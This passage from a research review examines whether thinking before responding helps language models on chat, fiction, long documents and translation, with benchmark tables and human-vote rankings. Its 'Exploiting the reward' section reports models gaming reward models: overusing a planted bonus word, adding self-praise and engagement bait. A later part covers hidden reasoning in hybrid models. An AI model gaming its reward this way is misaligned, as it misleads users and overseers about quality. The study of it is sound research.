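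After the mixed run, the thinking model scored 2.4 to 4.4 points higher than the direct baseline on all three benchmarks. Its lead on MATH-500 was 3.2 points after training on mathematics, compared with 0.6 after training on chat. That fits Bhaskar and colleagues' explanation that a reward model trained mostly on chat could not make thinking useful for mathematics. But MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. The direct baseline also gained more from the mathematics training than the thinking model did (8.5 points against 5.9).

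### Training prompts and the warm start

RLMT's usual prompts come from WildChat-IF, a part of WildChat. Bhaskar and colleagues tried replacing them with UltraFeedback, which Wu and colleagues used in some runs, and with a random sample from Tülu 3, a broad training set. The thinking model's chat average fell from 35.4 to 32.2 with UltraFeedback and to 25.5 with Tülu 3. Its creative writing score fell less, from 80.9 to 78.0 and 76.4. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the lower scores to UltraFeedback's relatively simple prompts and to the many mathematics problems and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) in Tülu 3.

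They trained only thinking models in this comparison, so it shows how prompts affect the final score but not the gain from thinking. Simple prompts might help a direct baseline just as little. The direct baseline trained on WildChat-IF had a chat average of 32.1, so switching to UltraFeedback lowered the thinking model's score about as much as not thinking would have.

The amount of data mattered less. The thinking model trained on about 2,000 WildChat-IF prompts scored 32.1, the same as the direct baseline trained on the full 8,000. Nearly all of the benefit of the additional prompts was on AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 44.1% to 52.3%, while the WildBench score barely changed.

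The model that wrote the warm-start examples may also affect the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the original examples, is itself a thinking model, so its responses might suit a model that plans. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore repeated the warm start and GRPO with examples from GPT-4.1-mini, this time training both the thinking model and the direct baseline. The thinking model still led on the chat average, by 5.4 points after the warm start and 3.5 after GRPO, compared with 4.4 and 3.3 with Gemini's examples. But its result on creative writing changed from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 0.7, and on MMLU-Redux it went from level with the direct baseline to 4 points behind.

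### The reward model

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained the same pair with ArmoRM, a weaker reward model than their usual Skywork model, and with the second version of Skywork, a stronger one trained on more carefully curated data.

| Reward model | Chat, direct | Chat, thinking | Creative writing, direct | Creative writing, thinking | MMLU-Redux, direct | MMLU-Redux, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
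| None (warm start only) | 7.1 | 11.5 | 75.2 | 75.1 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| ArmoRM | 8.8 | 14.8 | 71.2 | 63.3 | 58.9 | 54.6 |
| Skywork, version 1 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| Skywork, version 2 | 33.1 | 39.0 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 55.6 | 47.7 |

How much thinking hurt creative writing depended on the reward model as well as the task. The thinking model scored 7.9 points lower than the direct one with ArmoRM, 3.3 lower with the first Skywork model and 1.8 lower with the second. Before reinforcement learning the two models wrote equally well, so most of the ArmoRM gap arose during training, which lowered the thinking model's score nearly three times as much as the direct model's. At least part of the thinking model's poor result on creative writing in this pair therefore comes from the reward model.

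But a better reward model did not turn the loss into a gain, and the chat results did not follow its strength either. In chat, thinking led by 6.0 points with the weakest reward model, 3.3 with the middle one and 5.9 with the strongest. With ArmoRM, about 70% of the lead came from AlpacaEval 2, where the thinking model scored 43.3% and the direct baseline 30.9%. Each of these numbers comes from a single training run, so the order could easily change if the runs were repeated.

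Bhaskar and colleagues write that a strong reward model can preserve performance outside chat. This is hard to reconcile with their MMLU-Redux results, where the thinking model lost 13 points during training with the strongest of the three reward models. Training with a reward model that ranks chat responses better may still do nothing to preserve accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Wang and colleagues also trained their matched pairs with reward models of two sizes. On AlpacaEval 2, the models that thought first led by an average of 3.2 points with the 3-billion-parameter reward models and 4.2 points with the 8-billion-parameter ones. All of that increase came from the runs that used the larger reward model to rank responses instead of scoring them, where the average lead was 5.0 points. On WildBench, the average lead was 2.9 points with both sizes. A better reward may therefore make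 thinking somewhat more useful, but the lead grew on only one of the two benchmarks.

The reward model might also limit the gain because it scores only the response. When two responses get similar scores, training can't favour the one with the better thought behind it. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* measured how closely the scores of responses correlate with the scores of their thoughts. GPT-4o scored both, judging the thoughts against checklists written for each prompt, and the correlation was between 0.46 and 0.50. Among responses with similar scores, the quality of the thoughts still varied widely.

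The method built on this finding gives a bonus only for what the response's score does not already predict:

> bonus = λ × max(0, checklist score − α × response score)

Here α is a running estimate of the usual ratio between the two scores, and λ sets the size of the bonus. A good thought that led to an equally good response gets no bonus. GPT-4.1 compared responses from models trained with and without the bonus. Averaged over three test sets, the bonus-trained version's win rate was 8 to 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate for each of five models. This makes it more likely that the judge caused the drop that Bhaskar and colleagues saw when they scored thoughts.

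### Exploiting the reward

A model can raise its reward without writing better responses, and thinking first could also help it do this. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this with a deliberately flawed reward, adding half a standard deviation to the score of any response that contained the word "absolutely". They then trained the thinking and direct Llama models for 100 steps.

At the start, 1% of the thinking model's responses and 3% of the direct model's contained the word. These shares were 15% and 3% after 40 steps, and 96% and 19% after 70. By step 100, both were about 95%.

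The thinking model learned the trick sooner even though it had fewer chances to discover it. GRPO can reward a word only if at least one response in the group contains it, and

> chance that a group of 8 contains the word = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

which is about 8% when p is 1% and 22% when p is 3%. One possible reason for the faster learning is that a single habit in the thought, such as planning an emphatic tone, makes the word likelier throughout the response. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test this, and with one run of each model the gap in timing might be luck. The similar final figures are less surprising. As long as the word earns a bonus, training pushes both models towards using it, until nearly every response in a group has it and the bonus no longer separates them.

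Real reward models have unintended flaws. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for four familiar signs of these flaws in responses to the AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench prompts, comparing each model's responses before and after GRPO.

| Change during GRPO | Direct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Length (words) | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Responses ending with engagement bait (percentage points) | +17.6 | +23.2 |
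| Responses with self-praise (percentage points) | +11.4 | +21.7 |

Engagement bait is a closing offer meant to keep the conversation going, and self-praise is a phrase such as "Here is a comprehensive response". An offer to continue is sometimes useful, but it's hard to see how being told that a response is thorough helps a user. The thinking model did not become wordier than the direct model and added fewer than half as many bullet points, but it gained about twice as much self-praise.

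The benchmarks correct for only some of these differences. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length, and Bhaskar and colleagues ran Arena-Hard with style control, which adjusts for formatting as well. None of their benchmarks adjusts for self-praise, so if it raises the judges' scores, the thinking model keeps that advantage, while the direct baseline loses any advantage from its bullet points on Arena-Hard. Nobody has measured how much of the thinking model's lead comes from this uneven correction.

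A simple model shows how a higher score can overstate an improvement. Suppose the reward model's score R is the sum of a response's true quality Q and an error E, and that Q and E are independent and normally distributed. If we choose responses for their high scores, then on average

> gain in Q = gain in R × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

If quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, only half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. That share may be lower after training, which selects more strongly than picking from a fixed set because it shifts the model towards whatever scores well, including text unlike anything the reward model learned from. A separate judge would expose the error only if it didn't make the same one, and two language models that learned from similar preferences may both favour a response that claims to be thorough. A modest lead in a preference score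 is therefore good evidence that thinking helped the model satisfy the judge, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the response.

### When reward makes thinking worth learning

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, set out a theory of when reward can teach a model to think, even though thinking is not directly rewarded. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning. An agent in a state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards worth less.

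A thought Markov decision process adds a thought state τ and a set of thought actions to a standard Markov decision process. A thought action c changes τ to τ′, but it earns no reward and doesn't change the state s. For a language model, s is the request and the response written so far, τ is the text of the thought, and writing another word of the thought is a thought action. The agent chooses its next action based on both s and τ, so a different thought can lead to a different response.

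Let v(s, τ) be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it carries on with its present policy, and q(s, τ, a) the same quantity if it first takes the ordinary action a. When the policy is updated exactly, a thought is selected if

> γ v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a

For a thought to be worthwhile, the agent must be able to do better after it than by acting at once, and by enough to make up for the delay. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the best immediate action is worth 0.50, the state after the thought must be worth more than 0.50 / 0.9, or about 0.56.

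Thinking depends on what the agent can already do. In one example, an agent has to walk along a row of ten squares to a goal. Its initial policy moves it away from the goal in one thought state and towards the goal in the other. After one update, the agent has learned to switch to the second thought state and then walk. After ten updates, it goes straight to the goal from every square without thinking. Hanna and Corrado prove that, in general, an optimal policy never thinks, because it could take the same action sooner.

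That result assumes a policy that can map every state to the right action. A language model may be unable to learn to do a long calculation or make a detailed plan without thinking first, so it could still need to think. RLMT also uses GRPO without a discount for the length of a thought, so thinking does not itself lower the reward.

Hanna and Corrado checked their condition on 11 language models by asking them to add five four-digit numbers. Accuracy rose in every model when the prompt included a worked-out thought, going from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the researchers supplied the thought, and it contained the correct partial sums, so the models had only one addition left to do. The test shows that a good thought makes a good answer more likely, but it doesn't show whether the models would write such a thought themselves.

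For chat, v is the expected score from the reward model. Under the theory, training will then favour a kind of thought when the model already tends to write higher-scoring responses after it. Thoughts don't need to help on average for this to happen, which would explain why training made them useful in the zero pairs, where some sampled thoughts presumably already led to better responses than others. RLMT's format also required a thought every time, so the model only had to learn what to think.

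The condition also fits the decline on IFEval, since checking a constraint in the thought does not raise v if the reward model can't detect violations. A thought can also meet the condition by reliably leading to flattery that the reward model scores highly, rather than to better advice.

In another experiment, Hanna and Corrado trained an agent to walk to either of two corners of a grid, with a symbol for each corner, and then rewarded it for visiting both in order. An agent that could output the symbols as thoughts learned this much faster than one that couldn't. The agent without thoughts also began to learn, however, because a few steps in one direction had the same effect as the symbol and set off the rest of the walk. This is relevant to direct baselines because a language model can similarly reason in its visible response.

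### Direct baselines that start to think

Zhu and colleagues found this kind of substitution in the hybrid Qwen3 models they trained on mathematics with thinking switched off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, words and phrases that signal reconsideration, such as "wait", rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. They also measured whether the original model assigned each response a higher probability with thinking on or off. By this measure, the trained model's responses resembled thinking more than the original's non-thinking responses did in 94% of comparisons, compared with 86% and 84% for the two smaller models.

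Tripling the changes that training had made to the 8-billion-parameter model's weights raised its accuracy to 72%, close to the 74% that the original model reached with thinking on. About half of the responses then contained the marker that closes a thought, although the model had never opened one. The original model never wrote that marker in 1,260 non-thinking responses.

The reward checked only the final answer, but training still favoured this style, perhaps partly because of how GRPO weights responses. In a group of five, a lone correct response gets an advantage of +1.79, while each of four correct responses gets only +0.45. Correct responses to hard questions therefore have the most influence, and these responses also resembled thinking the most. Among responses to the same question, the correct ones resembled thinking slightly more than the wrong ones. A single update with these advantages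 moved the model's internal activations towards its thinking mode, and shuffling the advantages within each group removed the effect.

Preference rewards might cause less of this drift, since open second-guessing would look clumsy in a condolence letter, but Zhu and colleagues tested only mathematics. If the drift occurs, a matched comparison will underestimate how much thinking improves on a truly direct response, because the baseline gets some of the same benefit by reasoning in its visible response.

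The Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models in the RLMT experiments have no thinking mode, so they avoid the most obvious form of this problem. If the direct baseline had moved its planning into its responses, they should also have grown more during GRPO than the thinking model's responses did, but they didn't. These lengths are averages over chat prompts, though, so the direct baselines may still have shown more working on mathematics.

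*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) explains why a single limit on response length is a poor safeguard against hidden reasoning in hybrid models. A limit low enough to catch hidden reasoning about simple questions flags almost every legitimate response to complex ones, while a limit high enough for complex questions misses nearly all the hidden reasoning about simple ones. Comparing each response's length and style with what the original model writes for the same prompt with thinking off would be more reliable.

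## Experiments on fiction, long documents and translation

In the chat experiments, thinking usually raised creative writing scores, but not reliably. Other studies focus on one kind of writing, so they can fit the reward to the task, but few include a direct baseline.

### Very long documents

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a model to write documents of several thousand words. They started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B and used GRPO on real user requests that call for long responses. The reward combined three scores:

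- The length score depends on a range of word counts that another model predicts for each request. A response within the range scores 1. If the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, a response of 1,350 words scores 0.5, and one that is far too long also loses points.
- The writing score comes from a reward model trained on pairs of responses to writing requests, which people had labelled.
- The format score checks for one thought followed by one response, and penalises repetition.

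The experiment compared a version trained to think before responding with one trained to respond directly, using the same base model, requests and rewards. The thinking version's writing score started close to zero, well below the direct version's, because the model first had to learn the format. It then caught up and finished higher. Thinking also started behind and finished ahead in Thought Preference Optimization, so a short training run could easily have favoured responding directly.

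To test the models, Wu, Bai and colleagues collected 100 writing requests, 40 of which call for more than 2,000 words. A language model compared each response with those of six other systems, and the results gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess. The direct version rose from about 200 to 668 during training, while the thinking version reached 1,221. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of d points implies a win rate of

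> 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is 96% for a lead of 553. The chat experiments implied win rates of only 54% to 57%.

The two versions scored almost the same on a second benchmark, WritingBench. It has 1,200 requests, and a small critic model scores each response from 1 to 10. The thinking version averaged 8.12 and the direct version 8.04. The gap was largest in literature and art, but it was at most 0.2 points in any of the six subject areas.

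The direct version's ranking also differs across benchmarks. It scores above Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on WritingBench, but its Elo rating is 243 points lower than that model's and about the same as a 7-billion-parameter chat model's. Length may explain part of this. The thinking version had consistently higher length scores during training, and its biggest lead on WritingBench, 7.4 against 7.0, was on criteria about length. The judge in the Elo comparisons had instructions to consider whether a response was as long as the user would expect. Planning may therefore have helped mainly by getting long responses to the requested length, which is useful for a 3,000-word report but would matter much less for a short poem.

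The two versions also had different prompts. The thinking prompt included instructions to consider style, tone, audience and structure, and to refine the work, while the direct prompt included only a request for the finished text. Training probably made this difference less important, but the comparison isn't perfectly matched. The study's human evaluation doesn't isolate the effect of thinking either, because it compares the final model with two other thinking models.

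The thoughts grew longer during training and then levelled off. Wu, Bai and colleagues suggest that once a plan is good enough, drafting whole paragraphs in the thought adds little and uses up space that the response needs. Their final model, which also had extra pretraining on books, still didn't always follow its plans. When a user asked for a 400-word ghost story with clear logic, the model's thought included a reminder to check for inconsistencies, but in the story the narrator remembers their mother rocking them to sleep and a paragraph later reveals that she died giving birth to them.

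### Planning the next chapter of a novel

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel. They rewarded each plan by how much it helped predict the chapter the author actually wrote, without using a reward model.

The model receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the same model then calculates how predictable the real chapter is with and without the plan. The measure is perplexity (PPL), which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. The improvement is

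> I = [1 − PPL(chapter | story information, plan) / PPL(chapter | story information)] × 100

If a plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.6, the improvement is 2%, which earns the full reward of 1. An improvement of 1% to 2% earns 0.9, one of 0.05% to 1% earns 0.5, and anything less earns nothing. Because these small percentages apply to every token, a 2% improvement makes a chapter of 2,500 tokens about 10²² times more probable.

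Gurung and Lapata used 30 novels published in 2024 or later, to reduce the chance that the model had already seen them, and kept four for testing. The frozen model wrote five chapters per test novel from each kind of plan, and people who work in creative writing compared them. With one judgment per pair, each comparison had 20 judgments. The percentages that Gurung and Lapata report for their 7-billion-parameter model correspond to these counts:

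| Comparison | Wins | Losses | No preference | Win rate without ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained plan against no plan | 13 | 4 | 3 | 76.5 |
| Trained plan against untrained plan | 11 | 6 | 3 | 64.7 |
| Untrained plan against no plan | 12 | 6 | 2 | 66.7 |

If people had no real preference, a split as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, and one as uneven as 11 to 6 about a third of the time. So there is some evidence that a trained plan is better than none, but very little that the training itself mattered. Length can't explain the result, since chapters averaged about 1,480 words both with a trained plan and with no plan.

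The same frozen model wrote the chapters in every row, so the comparisons isolate the effect of adding a plan, but they don't show whether training a model to plan beats training it to write directly. Gurung and Lapata fine-tuned a version to write chapters without a plan, but its output became repetitive and it won only 3 of 20 comparisons with the untrained model.

Chapters written with the trained plan won about 80% of the decided judgments on creativity and language against chapters written without a plan, but only 53% on plot and 47% on characters. The plan probably helped so little with plot because both versions had the synopsis, which already determined much of what would happen.

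Results by genre come from very few judgments:

| Genre | Perplexity improvement, untrained plan (%) | Perplexity improvement, trained plan (%) | Trained plan against no plan (wins, losses, ties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68 | 1.68 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Fantasy | 0.50 | 1.11 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Romance | 0.27 | 0.91 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Historical | −0.33 | 0.60 | 6, 2, 2 |

Gurung and Lapata describe the effect in their abstract as more pronounced in science fiction and fantasy. The perplexity results support this, but the judges were evenly split on fantasy. They were unanimous on science fiction, though that result comes from a single novel. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained plan won only 53% of decided judgments against no plan across all genres.

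The reward also matches readers' preferences only loosely. Across 60 comparisons, the correlation between a plan's perplexity improvement and the judges' preferences was 0.33. One published plan, produced after training, jumps ahead to the end of the novel and keeps repeating that the chapter ends with a sense of closure. It improved perplexity by 2.58%, compared with 1.50% for an earlier plan that sets out the chapter's scenes in order. After training, only 30% of the three-word sequences in the plans were new, down from 61%, and the rest came from the story information. The model may have learned to remind the writer of relevant details more than to invent new ones.

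### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly on Chinese creative writing and changed the reward model. Like Wang and colleagues, they used a generative reward model, which writes out a comparison of two responses. Theirs first writes criteria specific to the request, then criticises both responses and scores each from 0 to 10.

During training, the writing model produces a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm picks one at random as the reference. A response that beats the reference gets +1 and any other gets −1. If the reward model ranks responses consistently, the kth best of 16 beats 16 − k of the other 15 and loses to k − 1, so averaged over possible references its reward is

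> [(16 − k) − (k − 1)] / 15 = (17 − 2k) / 15

The fourth best response gets 0.6 on average regardless of its margin of victory, so a flaw that greatly inflates a score adds no more reward than a narrow win. The algorithm drops prompts on which nearly every response beats the reference or nearly every one loses to it, because the model learns very little from them.

Jia and colleagues compared this method with GRPO and an ordinary reward model, starting from a base model and from one they had already trained to think. They tested the models on WritingBench and on 211 writing requests of their own, for which a separate reward model scored the responses.

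| Starting model | Training | WritingBench | Own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model | Ordinary reward | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model | Comparison reward | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Thinking model | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Thinking model | Ordinary reward | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Thinking model | Comparison reward | 8.68 | 3.93 |

A model whose responses had partly degenerated into gibberish got the highest WritingBench score, 8.87. This makes WritingBench scores hard to trust for models trained by reinforcement learning, including the two versions of LongWriter-Zero that scored almost the same.

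People also compared responses to 166 requests. The thinking model trained with the comparison reward beat its starting model 47 times, lost 13 and tied 106. It beat the version trained with the ordinary reward 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Writing-Zero* doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because it varies the reward and has no matched runs with and without a thought. In each of the three published examples that compare the two trained versions of the thinking model, the thoughts open almost identically but the responses differ. Three examples are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that changing the reward affected the final writing more than the planning.

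The method could still make a later test of thinking fairer. In models trained from the base model, needless explanation of the response's own merits made up 22% of the average response with the ordinary reward and 4.5% with the comparison reward. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, thinking models learned more self-praise than direct models did. A reward that discourages self-praise would make it easier to tell whether the thinking models' planning had improved.

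### How well can anyone judge fiction?

Gurung and Lapata had three people judge the same 20 pairs of chapters, with one chapter in each pair written from an untrained plan and the other with no plan. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.21 on overall quality and 0.06 on language. These pairs were probably hard to judge, but differences between a thinking model and its direct baseline may be just as subtle.

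Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested automated judges on a much larger scale in *LitBench*. They collected stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction from prompts and readers upvote the stories they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, and the training set has 43,827. Every story had at least 10 upvotes, and the preferred story in each pair had clearly more upvotes despite being posted later, so it couldn't have won just by being online longer. The preferred story was longer in 65% of the raw pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

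Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge, agreed with the readers on 73% of pairs. Small open models agreed on 56% to 60%. Reward models trained on the Reddit pairs agreed on 78%, whether they scored each story separately or read two stories and chose the better one.

When Fein and colleagues trained judge models to write a rationale before choosing, accuracy fell to 72%. They suggest that rationales add noise when the question is literary quality. The models may also have picked up mistakes from GPT-4.1, which wrote the rationales they learned from and was a less accurate judge than they could have been. This result concerns judging stories, and reasoning might still help a model write them.

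Reddit votes are an imperfect standard. Winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke, which suits a forum for short fiction but might not suit a literary novel. Fein and colleagues therefore also tested their best reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 10 to 13 people voted between the stories that the reward model ranked highest and lowest for each prompt. Voters chose the higher-ranked story only 56.4% of the time, even though stories from opposite ends of the ranking should have been the easiest to judge.

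An unreliable judge pulls a win rate towards 50%. Let p be the share of pairs in which readers prefer the thinking model's story, and q the share of pairs in which the judge agrees with readers. If its mistakes don't favour either model, the measured win rate is

> pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + (2p − 1)(2q − 1) / 2

Suppose readers prefer the thinking model's stories 60% of the time. A judge that agrees with readers 73% of the time would prefer those stories about 55% of the time, and one that agrees 56.4% of the time would prefer them about 51% of the time. Detecting the preference would take about 5 times as many comparisons with the first judge as with a perfect one, and about 60 times as many with the second. If an automated test shows little or no gain on fiction, that is therefore weak evidence that readers wouldn't notice a difference. A judge's mistakes can also favour one side. For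 example, a judge that favours neatly planned plots more than readers do will exaggerate the benefit of planning.

Jia and colleagues' results complicate the search for a better judge, because a model's accuracy on existing pairs didn't predict how well it worked as a reward for training a writing model. In a test of cultural and creative writing, their comparison model picked the preferred response in only 57.5% of pairs, while their ordinary reward model reached 64.7%. Yet the comparison model gave better results as a reward on their own test.

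### Variety

A preference reward scores responses one at a time or against each other, so it doesn't measure whether a model gives a thousand users nearly the same story. Win rates don't measure this either. Thinking might increase variety if the model considers several ideas before choosing one, or reduce it if its planning always leads to the same safe choice.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tests whether thinking affects the variety of a model's stories, using two model families. It measures how similar the stories are with an automated judge that chooses which candidate story is most like a reference. Qwen3's stories were more alike with thinking on (a self-similarity of 89.8) than with it off (83.5). The paper reports the opposite for OLMo 3.1, whose thinking version scored 3.7 points lower. The two OLMo versions were trained separately, so their training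 may account for the difference. The paper concludes that thinking has at most a mild effect on variety, and that the effect depends on the model family.

Reinforcement learning may be the greater threat to variety. Wu, Bai and colleagues noticed that their model had begun to open stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning" because the writing reward model scored them well. They also found it inserting sophisticated words that added nothing. In Gurung and Lapata's experiment, where the reward came from real novels, 33.2% of the words in a chapter were distinct with a trained plan and 32.7% without one. However, this measures only vocabulary within a chapter, and a model could vary its words while telling the same story every time.

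### Revising drafts

*R2-Write* (2026) examines why thinking has brought only modest gains in open-ended writing. It compares the thoughts of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models on WritingBench and on mathematics problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label patterns in both. The models often checked their work and backtracked on mathematics, which helped them reach correct answers, but they rarely did either on writing.

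This could mean that models would write better if they learned to revise, or that revising helps less when there is no definite error to find. Thought Preference Optimization gives some reason to doubt the first explanation. Its specific prompt required a draft and an evaluation every time, yet creative writing still came last of 20 categories when GPT-4 judged the results.

Translation is better suited to studying revision, since a translator can compare a draft with the source text. It also looked promising for thinking in general, because the language and translation category gained consistently in Thought Preference Optimization. But *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) reports that general-purpose reasoning models don't seem to benefit from thinking before they translate. Both findings may be right, because the category also covered other language tasks, and the models in Thought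 Preference Optimization learned to think from preferences over responses.

A thought before a translation may contain reasoning about the text, a first attempt at translating it, or both. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* puts these in different training examples. In some, a teacher model explains how to get from the source to the translation, and in others it writes a draft and refines it over several rounds. Training on the drafts could improve translation because the model gets another try, with little reasoning involved.

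To separate the two, an experiment needs three scores: D for a direct translation, R for a visible draft followed by a revision, and T for a translation after a hidden thought that contains a draft. Then

> T − D = (R − D) + (T − R)

Suppose a model scores 80 when it answers directly, 83 when it revises a draft without a hidden thought, and 84 when it thinks before responding. Thinking appears to add 4 points, but revision alone would have added 3 of them. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) includes a revision task called post-editing, in which the model gets a source text and a draft translation and must return only an improved version. Any gain on this task is measured against the draft, so the study would have to vary thinking separately to attribute the gain to it.

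Drafting is unlikely to explain the whole gain in Thought Preference Optimization. Language and translation also ranked near the top with the generic prompt, which produced thoughts too short to contain a draft of more than a few sentences.

*Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) creates its direct baseline by replacing the contents of the thought with a sentence that announces a direct translation, often on the grounds that the text is easy. This removes the reasoning and keeps the format, but it can also label a difficult text as easy, which might make the model translate less carefully.

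More thinking doesn't reliably improve literary translation. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* limited the thoughts of three DRT models, a family that reasons before translating, to between 100 and 2,000 tokens. Averaging the three models' automated scores gives:

| Test | 100 tokens | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaphorTrans | 74.6 | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.6 |
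| LitEval-Corpus | 63.7 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 65.4 |
| WMT24-Literary | 72.6 | 69.8 | 73.5 | 73.2 | 71.3 |

On MetaphorTrans, all three models improved with a larger thinking budget, and about two thirds of the average gain came from raising it from 100 to 200 tokens. A limit of 100 tokens may have cut thoughts off before they were finished, as happened when Bhaskar and colleagues shortened their model's plans. On the other two tests, only the largest model (14 billion parameters) clearly did better with 2,000 tokens than with 100. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 63.0 to 57.2 on WMT24-Literary. MetaphorTrans may resemble the models' training material, in which case longer thoughts helped with a familiar kind of sentence and not with literary translation in general.

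## Human votes on deployed models with and without thinking

Most of the experiments so far used small models and automated judges. Voting sites collect preferences from people who use the models, including the strongest models that companies sell, and they collect far more than the 50 blind rankings in the RLMT experiments. But the models are not matched pairs, so thinking is only one possible reason for a preference.

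### OpenAI's first comparison

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1-preview, reports an early human comparison of that model with GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model. Human trainers read anonymous responses from both models to challenging open-ended prompts in many domains. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model did not suit every use. Since o1-preview was also more accurate on MMLU's exam questions (92.3% against 88.0%), greater accuracy did not guarantee that people preferred its writing.

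The two models differ in more than thinking, since OpenAI had also trained o1-preview with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. Later votes suggest that ordinary chat training can matter more. In the creative writing ranking on Arena (2026), formerly called Chatbot Arena, o1-preview was 169th on November 22, 2026, ahead of the GPT-4o versions from May and August 2024 (203rd and 216th). But a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, which also doesn't think before responding, was 92nd, well ahead of both o1-preview and the full o1 (152nd).

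### Votes in the middle of a conversation

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off removes many of these differences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) did this for three Claude models from Anthropic. Showdown is a ranking based on votes in Scale AI's chat application, where people can talk to models from several companies and switch between them whenever they like.

The application occasionally asks a user in the middle of a conversation to compare two responses to their latest message. Users can decline, but only before they see either response. One response comes from the model they have been talking to and the other from an opponent. Both appear as the models write them, with the models' names hidden. The user chooses the left response, the right one, "both good" or "both bad". The application then reveals the names and continues the conversation from the winning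 response.

This method collects votes from people while they are using a chatbot for their own purposes, including when they ask follow-up questions. The comparison is also uneven, because one of the two models may have written much of the conversation so far. Scale AI therefore added a term to its ranking model for whether a model had already taken part in the conversation.

The scores come from a Bradley-Terry model and use the Elo scale, with Llama 4 Maverick fixed at 1000. Style control adds the measurable differences between the two responses to the equation:

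> P(response 1 preferred) = σ(β₁ − β₂ + γ₁ΔL + γ₂ΔM + γ₃ΔT)

Here σ is the logistic function, and β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the two models. ΔL is the difference in length (in tokens), ΔM the difference in the number of Markdown elements such as headings and lists, and ΔT the difference in loading time. The regression estimates the three γs together with the strengths, so a model's estimated strength reflects only the wins that length, formatting and loading time don't explain. In the raw votes, a response 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

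With all three corrections, each Claude model scored lower with thinking on. The last column is the win rate that the gap implies on the usual Elo scale.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Gap | Implied win rate for thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1093.6 | 1067.2 | −26.4 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1065.8 | 1039.3 | −26.5 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1075.0 | 1032.9 | −42.1 | 44 |

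The confidence intervals extend 5 to 10 points on either side of each score and don't overlap within any pair. These gaps are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the corrections account for a good part of them.

### Ranks before and after the corrections

Voters on Showdown tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Correcting for this lowers the scores of slow models, and models that think before responding are usually slow. Scale AI published every model's rank with no correction, with each of three corrections alone, and with all three together. In this table, the first number in each cell is the rank without thinking and the second is the rank with thinking.

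| Model | No correction | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 7 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 / 6 | 7 / 9 | 3 / 8 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 / 7 | 4 / 8 | 3 / 9 | 5 / 9 | 3 / 8 |

Before any correction, both Opus models ranked the same with and without thinking, and Sonnet 4 ranked two places lower with thinking. After correcting for loading time alone, the two versions of each model were two to four places apart. Correcting for length alone also produced a gap for each model, and an even wider one for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which suggests that the thinking versions wrote longer responses.

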